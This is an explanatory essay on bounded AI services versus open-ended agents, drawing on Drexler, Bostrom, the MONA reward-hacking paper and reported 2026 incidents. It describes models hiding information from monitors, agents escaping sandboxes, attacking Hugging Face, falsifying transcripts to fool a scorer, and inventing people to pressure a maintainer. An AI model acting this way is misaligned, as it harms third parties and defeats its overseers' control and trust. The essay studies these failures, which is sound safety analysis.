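# Self-improving general AI as a bounded service, and the time between narrow and general capability

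## The two questions and the terms they need

A self-improving general AI would be a computer system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including building better AI. Researchers have discussed the possibility since around 1960. Many regard it as dangerous, because a machine that keeps getting more capable while pursuing its own goal might become impossible to correct. Others think that much of the danger comes from the machine having its own goal, and that engineers could get the same benefits from AI that performs limited tasks for clients.

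A company that wants an AI to design better AI could build a system with "better AI" as a standing goal, which chooses its own projects, asks for computing power and continues until somebody stops it. Or it could build a system that takes one research task, returns a result and stops. For example, an engineer might ask for a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth less computing. The system gets two days and a fixed number of chips and returns a method with test results, and the engineer decides what to ask for next. Both systems might run on the same neural network and even find the same training method. But the system with the standing goal always has a use for more chips and time, whereas the other system's job ends when it returns the method.

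This raises two questions. The first is whether the company would be safer with the system that stops. The second is how much time will pass between AI that is strong at particular tasks and AI that is strong at nearly all of them. The second question matters to the first because a safer design helps only if it arrives early enough and stays competitive for long enough. If engineers need three years to work out and test the design that stops, and the step from narrow to general capability takes one, companies will reach general capability with whatever design they have. Even if there is plenty of time, if the system with the standing goal does the same research at half the cost, the company's rivals have a reason to build it, and the company has a reason to follow them. The time pressure would ease a good deal if the safer design were also cheaper, as some of its advocates believe.

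### From Good's machine to Drexler's services

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he advised giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

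A few years later, Good (1962) observed that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He also suggested that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, since the better one would replace it. A system that cares about its own future could therefore be reluctant to do AI research.

The version people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under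 control". Good even claimed that human survival depended on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on the date. It requires only that machines design other machines, not that any machine rewrite itself.

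Later writers often put the whole loop inside one system. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) considered an AI that stands to gain a great deal from an outcome but cannot change its own code. He argued that it would have a motive to break whatever protection prevented the change and, if that failed, to persuade or trick a human operator into making it. He expected outside restraints to end in "an arms race of measures and countermeasures". By 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the standard picture of the danger was a single agent (a system that acts to bring about a goal) that improves itself until nobody can stop it.

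Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology and a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, disagreed with this picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he started from what companies already do: they produce AI through research and development, and the AI performs tasks. He argued that if both kept improving, the result would be a growing collection of services that could eventually cover every task, including developing new services. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

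### Drexler's model in three claims

Drexler's first claim is that people can automate AI development task by task. Anyone who thinks that AI will gradually take over all human tasks has to include the tasks of AI researchers. These include devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler cites automated searches that had already found superior network designs, although people still had to define the search space. If this automation continues, the result is recursive improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to make better AI. This does not require self-improvement in the strict sense, where a system produces a better version of itself.

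Drexler also claims that general intelligence, by which he means an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, can be a set of services. For example, a hospital might want software to read a new kind of scan, which no existing service can do. One service would ask the doctors what they need, another would propose a design, and others would train and test the software. Once it was in use, another service would watch for errors. The hospital would then have an ability that nobody could buy a month earlier. The scan reader cannot build AI and does not need to. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

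"Intelligent" can describe the ability to learn or competence at a task. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert solves hard problems. In humans the two go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it, and releasing software that performs well but learns nothing further.

The remaining claim is that agents are optional products. Drexler expects people to want some agents, and his services include building them. But he denies that a general, self-modifying agent would give customers anything valuable that services could not. He concedes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

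These claims are not equally secure. The one about automating AI development follows almost directly from the assumption that AI can automate human work in general, and Good would presumably have accepted it. The claim about general intelligence is partly a choice of words, but it also predicts that a pool of services could match a single general system in practice. The claim about agents looks like the weakest of the three because it depends on what people will want to buy and build. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, found most of it close to common sense but questioned this claim. He reasoned that if services are less effective than an agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent, and he could not see why Drexler thought otherwise. He also noted that people had argued over much the same issue for years under the name "tool AI". Strange Cities'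 *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* includes the circumstances in which people would want agents anyway among the topics that Drexler says little about.

Drexler still holds his position. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which reviews two years of his articles, he writes that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity", and that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents. He offered the 2019 model as both a description and a recommendation, and someone could accept the recommendation while thinking the industry is heading elsewhere.

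### Agents and services, narrow and general

A **service** is an AI system, or a set of them, that performs tasks for a client, which can be a person or another program. Google Translate is a service. The word describes the system's role, regardless of how it was built.

An **agent** is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about a goal. Drexler admits that nobody has a sharp definition, but his rule of thumb is to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car qualifies, since it picks a route, changes lanes and reacts to traffic until it reaches the destination. The car also provides a service to its passenger, so a system can be both an agent and a service. The agents that worry people have long-term, open-ended goals, like the company's system that pursues "better AI" with no stopping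 point.

The worry rests on **instrumental convergence**, the claim that very different goals give a planner the same intermediate aims. Suppose three systems have the goals of building better AI, eradicating malaria and owning every postage stamp. All three would do better with more money and computers, and all three would fail if someone switched them off too soon. Each therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, although nobody gave it either aim. Bostrom's list of such aims, which Drexler goes through, also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call the resulting danger the Problem of Power-Seeking. They describe it as the problem that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are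 likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Drexler objects that the reasoning applies to planners with goals about the future, and a program that translates one sentence has no such goal.

A **narrow system**, or specialist, is built or trained for one kind of task. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is far better than any human at Go but cannot write a letter. A **general system** is a single system that can do most cognitive tasks or learn them quickly. Generality comes in degrees, and the clearest examples so far are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists some of their results, from passing the bar exam in March 2023, through silver and then gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025, to co-authoring new mathematical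 proofs. Several different models produced these results, so the list shows the range of this type of system, not of any one model. Still, much has changed since Drexler wrote. In 2019, Alexander could say that there was no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. A single language model can now translate, write software and do mathematics.

A system can know a lot without being general in this sense. Drexler's favourite example is a future translation program that draws on chemistry, history and human psychology to get every sentence right, but only translates text.

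Whether a system is an agent and whether it is general are therefore separate matters, and real systems fill all four combinations:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns an output and stops** | Google Translate | A language model answering a single question, such as GPT-4 on a bar exam question |
| **Agent: chooses actions over time towards a goal** | A self-driving car; AlphaZero over the course of a game | A language model working as a coding agent, such as Claude Code, which edits files and runs tests until the job is done |

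Some of these placements are debatable. Alexander counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, among the services, and a program that takes a board position and returns one move resembles a translator. But over a whole game, it pursues a win. The two general examples are even closer to each other, because the same language model can be in either cell. A developer can turn a system that answers questions into an agent without retraining it, by adding tools and a loop that feeds each result back to the model.

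All the systems in the table perform services, so calling a system a service does not show how safe it is or help the company choose between its two options. An AI that spends two days on a research task has to plan experiments, run them and react to what it finds, which makes it an agent by Drexler's rule of thumb. Both of the company's options could well be general agents. They differ in that one has a **bounded** task, with limits on its time and chips as well, and the other has a goal that never ends. "Bounded" can refer to task, time, resources, information or permitted actions, and a system can have tight limits on one of these and none on another.

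### Three intervals that people confuse

People who disagree about how fast the transition to advanced AI will go are often timing different things.

One interval starts when AI can do a fifth of the cognitive work that people do and ends when it can do all of it. The researcher Tom Davidson uses these end points in his model of AI takeoff, weighting tasks by economic value. Specialized AI systems alone could reach the starting point, by doing all of some jobs and none of others. At that stage AI is useful enough to sell and to study, while people still do most of the work and can check the machines. Companies could then try out bounded services and find out whether customers prefer them. From here on, "the window" means this interval unless another one is specified.

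A second interval, the one Drexler cares most about, runs from general services to autonomous general agents. He argues that very capable services can come first, and that people could use them to prepare for dangerous agents, for example by running simulated attacks against proposed defences and deploying the best ones early. The length of this interval depends at least as much on what people decide to build as on what is technically possible. If developers build general agents before services cover most kinds of work, there will be no such interval.

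The third runs from human-level to far superhuman capability. Good's intelligence explosion belongs here, and so does much of the debate about whether a single system could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. By then the window may have closed, and any safe design people want to rely on must already exist.

An invented timeline shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive work in year 0. Autonomous general agents go on sale in year 4. By year 6, AI can do all cognitive work, services cover everything, and AI is roughly at human level. It becomes far superhuman in year 7. The window lasts six years, but going from human-level to far superhuman capability takes one, so a person who predicts a slow transition and a person who predicts a fast one could both be right. Drexler's interval does not exist, because the agents arrive two years before the full set of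 services. The company with the bounded AI researcher has six years before general capability arrives, but it has to compete with agents after four.

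## What makes a service bounded, and whether bounds remove the motive to seek power

The company could bound its AI researcher with limits on task, time, resources, information and actions. Each limit rules out something different and fails in a different way.

### Five kinds of limit

A company can limit the task by asking only for a cheaper training method. Drexler expects this to limit the system's abilities too, because abilities the task does not need cost money. An efficient translation program, for example, will not be able to plan a vehicle's route. This held better for the specialised software of 2019 than it does for a language model, which a developer trains once and sells for thousands of different tasks. A task can also have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess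 could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Finding the best training method is similarly open-ended, whereas finding one that needs a tenth less computing has an end point. Drexler suggests checking that a system is keeping to its task by monitoring which other services it uses. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use cooking and delivery services, but a request to a service that designs neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

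A time limit can mean that the operator shuts the system down after two days and wipes its memory. This is fairly easy to check, because the operator controls the clock. Digital systems also keep their memory separate from the program, so the operator can use the same frozen program for many jobs without carrying anything from one to the next. But a program that runs for two days can leave behind something that lasts for years, such as a copy of itself or a flaw in the training method it returns. A time limit can also be part of the system's goal, so that nothing that happens after the two days affects its choices. That would remove the reason for leaving anything behind, but the operator can't tell whether a system has such a goal by timing it.

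The company can limit resources with a cap or a price. A cap of 100 chips rules out plans that need more, provided the system cannot get chips elsewhere. A meter on the company's own hardware will not register chips the system rents from somebody else. With a price, each hour of computing lowers the system's score during training. Drexler points out that this price need not match the market price, and that engineers could set it high enough to leave no spare capacity for planning anything outside the task. Neither a cap nor a price helps against harm that takes few resources, such as a single fraudulent email.

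Limits on information rely on the fact that anything missing from both a system's training and its inputs will be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill some gaps, but as Drexler notes, nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. He would also give AI systems that check each other's answers only the facts each needs for its job, to keep them from colluding. But many jobs require broad knowledge. An AI researcher has to understand computers, and much of that understanding would help it break into one. To check what a system has learned, engineers can train a second program to extract a particular kind of information from the system's internal states. If the second program can recognise images from those states, they must contain information about images. This method may fail when a system encodes information in a way that hides it.

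The company could limit its AI researcher's actions as ordinary computer security does, by letting it read only certain files and run experiments on a closed network, with separate software to enforce the permissions and keep a log. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider this sensible for tasks like managing a data centre's workload, where engineers understand the environment. They warn that most real settings offer very many ways to reach the same outcome, which makes it hard to draw up a safe list of actions. A series of harmless steps can also add up to something nobody would have allowed, and people may carry out a harmful plan that the system was only permitted to write. Some systems have also acted outside the scope their operators set.

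Most of these limits make power harder to get. Whether a system has a reason to seek it depends on its goal, and Drexler's main argument for bounded services is about that goal.

### Why a short task gives little reason to seek power

The argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. People usually cite this as a warning, because a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that the thesis also covers modest goals, so a system far more intelligent than any human could have the goal of finishing a two-day job.

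Bostrom claimed that instrumental convergence holds for a wide range of goals, but not all. Drexler objects that it requires a goal about the future, and his objection applies to this system too. The system gains nothing from staying switched on after its two-day job ends, or from a chip factory that would open in three years. Drexler concludes that pursuing such long-term aims would waste resources when a task is limited in scope and duration.

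Drexler thinks essentially all useful work comes in limited pieces or can be divided into them. Otherwise, the conclusion would matter little in practice. Each service behind the hospital's scan reader, for example, would have to finish its job within a limited budget and time. Even designing a system that designs other systems can be a job with a given set of machines and a short deadline.

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation, which means pushing a system harder to do better by some measure, makes the system less dangerous under two conditions, although many people in AI safety expect the reverse. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and it must penalise resource use and unintended effects. Distant effects then add nothing to the system's score and side effects lower it, so stronger optimisation should produce fewer of both. Somebody still has to specify which side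 effects matter to people. For this, Drexler proposes training models to predict human approval from news, fiction, legal codes and other records of how people react to what others do. If such a model misses a kind of harm, the objective will not penalise that harm.

He also concedes that something like the aims Bostrom describes would reappear in the AI economy as a whole. Useful software stays in use, competition improves technology, and successful services attract resources, as already happens in today's economy. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they together form an agent with a will of its own.

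### A deadline and a penalty

In an online discussion of Drexler's report, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the problem of a service that discovers it could do its limited job better by seizing many more resources. If it leaves them alone, it is not acting rationally given its goal. If it takes them, it seems rather unsafe, and it is hard to see in what sense its resources are bounded.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, who was defending the report, accepted that such a service would take them. He hoped it would have no way to seize a lot of resources and put them to good use before its time was up. He said he meant a limit on time, not a cap on the service's score.

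A cap on the score would do much less. Suppose a success is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. With unlimited time, a system can still raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 and beyond by checking its work again or guarding against shutdown, so it always has a use for more chips. A deadline ends this, but how much it helps depends on how quickly the system can acquire resources. A system couldn't build a chip factory in two days, but it might take over idle chips in the same building within minutes. As AI improves, faster systems will be able to do more in the same two days, so the deadline will protect the company less.

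An invented example shows how the sums can work out. A service has two days to find a training method and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. With its own chips, it succeeds with probability 0.90. If it also takes over another team's chips without permission, the probability rises to 0.98, but there is a 0.05 chance that somebody notices and stops the job, which then counts as a failure. The expected score from taking the chips is

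0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

Since this is more than 0.90, the service does better by taking the chips. It therefore has a reason to take chips that do not belong to it, even though it has a deadline and no interest in power for its own sake.

Suppose the service's goal also includes a penalty of 0.05 for using resources outside the task. The expected score from taking the chips falls to 0.931 − 0.05 = 0.881, and the service does better without them. The penalty removes the motive that remained under the time limit alone, and any penalty above 0.031 would be enough. Better monitoring would also remove it, if the chance of detection rose above about 8 percent. So would a deadline so tight that the extra chips arrived too late to help much. For example, if the chips raised the probability of success only to 0.93, taking them would give an expected score of 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88.

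This agrees with Drexler's full statement, in which he calls for penalties on resource use as well as limits on the objective. His shorter claim, that bounded tasks give no reason for long-term power-seeking, is true of the example, but the team still loses its chips.

The penalty also has to apply whether or not anybody notices. If the service loses 0.05 only when it is caught, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and taking the chips still yields 0.9285. A penalty that depends on detection would have to be larger than 0.62 to remove the motive. Engineers would therefore much prefer a system whose objective penalises unauthorised use itself to one whose objective penalises only being caught. But they have to produce such a system by training, and in training they can penalise only what they detect.

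### Whether bounded training gives bounded goals

The argument so far depends on the service having exactly the goal its designers gave it. Engineers train a neural network by rewarding some results and adjusting the network accordingly. They do not write the goal in directly, and they mostly cannot read the resulting system's inner workings. The argument from bounded goals therefore also needs the premise that a system trained on bounded tasks ends up with bounded goals.

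*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains why this might fail. It distinguishes a system that training has optimised for something from a system that itself optimises for something. Training reduces an image classifier's errors, but the finished classifier does not generally search for anything. Training could also produce a network that runs its own search, choosing options by some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer. The network's objective could differ from the one used in training, and safety properties of the training process might not carry over to the network.

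Suppose the company trains its AI researcher on thousands of two-day jobs. More computing power helps in every job, and every job ends on time because the operator ends it. A network with the goal of finishing the current job would score well. A network with the goal of gathering computing power might score just as well if training never gave it a safe opportunity to take more than its share. The company could not tell the two apart by their scores, and they would behave differently only in situations that training had not covered. Bounded training therefore does not guarantee bounded goals, although this example does not show that unbounded goals are likely.

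Drexler thinks that people overestimate the danger because human skills come together with human life goals. He argues that life goals do not arise naturally from learning limited tasks, even an unlimited range of them, so a system could learn in an open-ended way and then apply its skills to short jobs. He also says that the reward in reinforcement learning, where engineers train a system by scoring its actions, is a signal for adjusting the network and not something the network seeks. This is a fair reply to people who assume that every trained system seeks reward, but it also weakens his own case. If the network does not seek its reward, then a reward that covers only two days does not show that the network's goal is limited to those two days.

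### Training a system to look one step ahead

Shah later became the senior author of *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which builds a version of his time limit into training. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent **reward hacking**, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, where no step would earn the high score without the others.

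Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Training therefore reinforces an early move that sets up a later payoff, even if nobody understands why the move works. MONA removes all the later rewards and puts a judgement in their place:

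r₁ + approval of the current step

An overseer, either a person or another model, gives the approval based on an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the job, without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn to take steps that prepare for later ones, but only when the overseer understands why they are useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by misleading a human rater.

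They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same supervision for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each was valid and correct, not on whether together they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was exploiting this omission. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower in training than the other model but higher on good tests that neither had seen. The starting point was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there would be something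 to improve.

In the loan setting, the same language model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A second model monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged roughly that. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers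 swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance dropped sharply, whereas the MONA model's did not. This illustrates a weakness of limits on information, since the monitor read the full summaries and still missed the nationality conveyed by their tone.

The last setting was a small simulated grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It gets a point for each box, but a camera ends the game when it sees one go in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from DeepMind's released data:

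| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath, an independent researcher, took these numbers from the published files and did not repeat the full training runs.

A system trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one with ordinary training. In the loan setting, the lost reward came from discrimination, so losing it does no harm. But sometimes a strategy that no overseer understands is a good one. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have found such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. For the company, this could mean missing a training method that its own experts would have dismissed.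 How much is lost depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's approval is ideal, and does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on how well that expert would do from that point on. Still, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it was probably unnecessary for them.

Letting the overseer see results is an obvious way to improve its approval, but it brings the hacking back. When the researchers based approval in the loan setting on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model in training learned to pass nationality on to the copy. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with one that had learned from data. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, and Heath points out that an agent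 that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These runs are weak evidence of how much performance would eventually be lost, because they had at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run.

MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the company treats its two-day research job as one step, somebody has to be able to judge two days of AI research at once. If nobody can, the company needs shorter steps, whatever the deadline for the whole job.

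The results do not show whether bounded training produces bounded goals. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the trained system will behave. Language models learn by predicting one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that is coherent over longer spans. A model that developers have given a "character" might also pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. Ngo raised a similar doubt in 2020, arguing that a network trained short-sightedly could still learn to plan internally.

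The evidence is mixed. In the grid experiment, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit about as fast as a new agent learned the task. The loan experiment is less reassuring. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it covertly through tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

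## How capable systems have behaved when given bounded tasks

The MONA experiments used small or artificial settings. In 2026, AI developers and a British government institute reported on much more capable systems that had gone well outside the specific jobs they were given. Most of these jobs were cybersecurity tests, in which a tester asks a model to break into something, so the systems were already attacking one target when they turned to others.

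### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that each name a target program and one weakness in it. The model has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to use only the named weakness and warned that any other method would count as a failure. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents.

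This job was bounded in that each agent had one target, one permitted method, limited computing and a closed environment. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents on such jobs. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. Its staff had noticed agents exchanging messages during an earlier run of the same test, on 27 June, and had decided they did not need to stop it.

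About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer so they could trick it. The investigators had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent and solutions for roughly 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to tell apart, but on either account the agents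 were trying to pass the test they had been set.

The agents knew they were outside the limits of their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back on ethical grounds, and one declined to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### Jobs that cannot be done

Many of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

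The earlier example of the service that could take another team's chips helps to explain this. That service succeeded with probability 0.90 on its own chips, so it had a lot to lose if somebody stopped the job. Suppose instead that its job is impossible by permitted means, and that breaking the rules gives it a 0.02 chance of success. There is still a 0.05 chance that somebody notices and stops it. The expected score from breaking the rules is

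0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019,

compared with 0 for staying within them. Better monitoring would not remove this motive unless it caught every attempt, because a job that somebody stops scores no lower than a job that fails anyway. The threat in the ExploitGym instructions, that an agent would fail if it used another method, had the same weakness. A penalty of 0.05 for the unauthorised act itself would still work, since it brings the expected score down to −0.031.

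Penalties that depend on detection can also lead agents to try to deceive the detector, as the agents' response to the scorer illustrates. Within hours, they had found a shortcut to the right answer for any task, but they hesitated to use it because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the shortcut would have earned full marks. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators saw only small trials of such falsification, aimed at the scorer and not at people, although they warn that they could have missed subtler cases. They also had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and those systems made mistakes.

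### What the agents did for each other

Some of these agents helped others once their own job was over, which an agent that cared only about finishing its own job would have no reason to do. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after they had submitted their work and stopped running. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

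Many of the agents that took these risks believed they could no longer succeed themselves, so they had little to lose by helping. But one agent noted that the information would be of no use to it if its own attempt succeeded, and decided to share it anyway. This is hard to explain if an agent's goal ends when its task does. The sharing could be a habit from training, or the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

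OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It thinks the most likely explanation is that the models began doing the same through improvised channels, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

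Cheating had also increased during training. One task asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. When the proper tools were missing or broken, other agents earned rewards by searching their surroundings for tools they were not meant to use. As described earlier, engineers can penalise only what they detect, and in these cases they missed the cheating and rewarded it.

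Each training job was bounded, but the model learned habits that it could use in other jobs. This is some evidence against the idea that bounded training by itself produces bounded goals. It is not strong evidence about how far cheating spreads, because OpenAI was looking back at training in which many things changed at once. A controlled test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, closing the loopholes for only one, and compare their behavior on unrelated work.

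### An AI researcher that published its result

A case closer to the company's bounded AI researcher appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods and gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. This led to a significant improvement, the kind of result the company wants from its AI researcher.

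OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub page. The model followed the challenge's instructions. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

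Nobody was hurt, and the challenge moved forward. But a company in the same position would have lost control of a valuable training method, and switching off the model would not have restored that control. The model had two conflicting instructions, so its behavior could look like a misunderstanding. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made them comply for longer. If forgetting is part of the cause, shorter jobs should help.

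The same post describes another case, which forgetting does not explain. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised what it was sending and openly said this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model while it built new safeguards, including a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. Looking at the whole sequence helps catch harmful plans made up of harmless steps. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

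### How often it happens

The best figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

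In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this sequence, so they were not 19 independent failures.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. But AISI doubts that this fully explains what happened, because in other runs the agent acted the same way when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also could not establish when the agents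 understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI then ran a simulation in which an agent could try a similar attack without reaching anyone real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 percent of runs. The cyber filters were off in this test too.

| Test | Model | Runs that went out of scope |
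|---|---|---|
| August report: any unsanctioned action on the live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| September report: a completed attack in simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Help Net Security gives the September percentages without the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how precise they are. The September figures also include only successful attacks, whereas the August test counted unsanctioned actions even when they failed.

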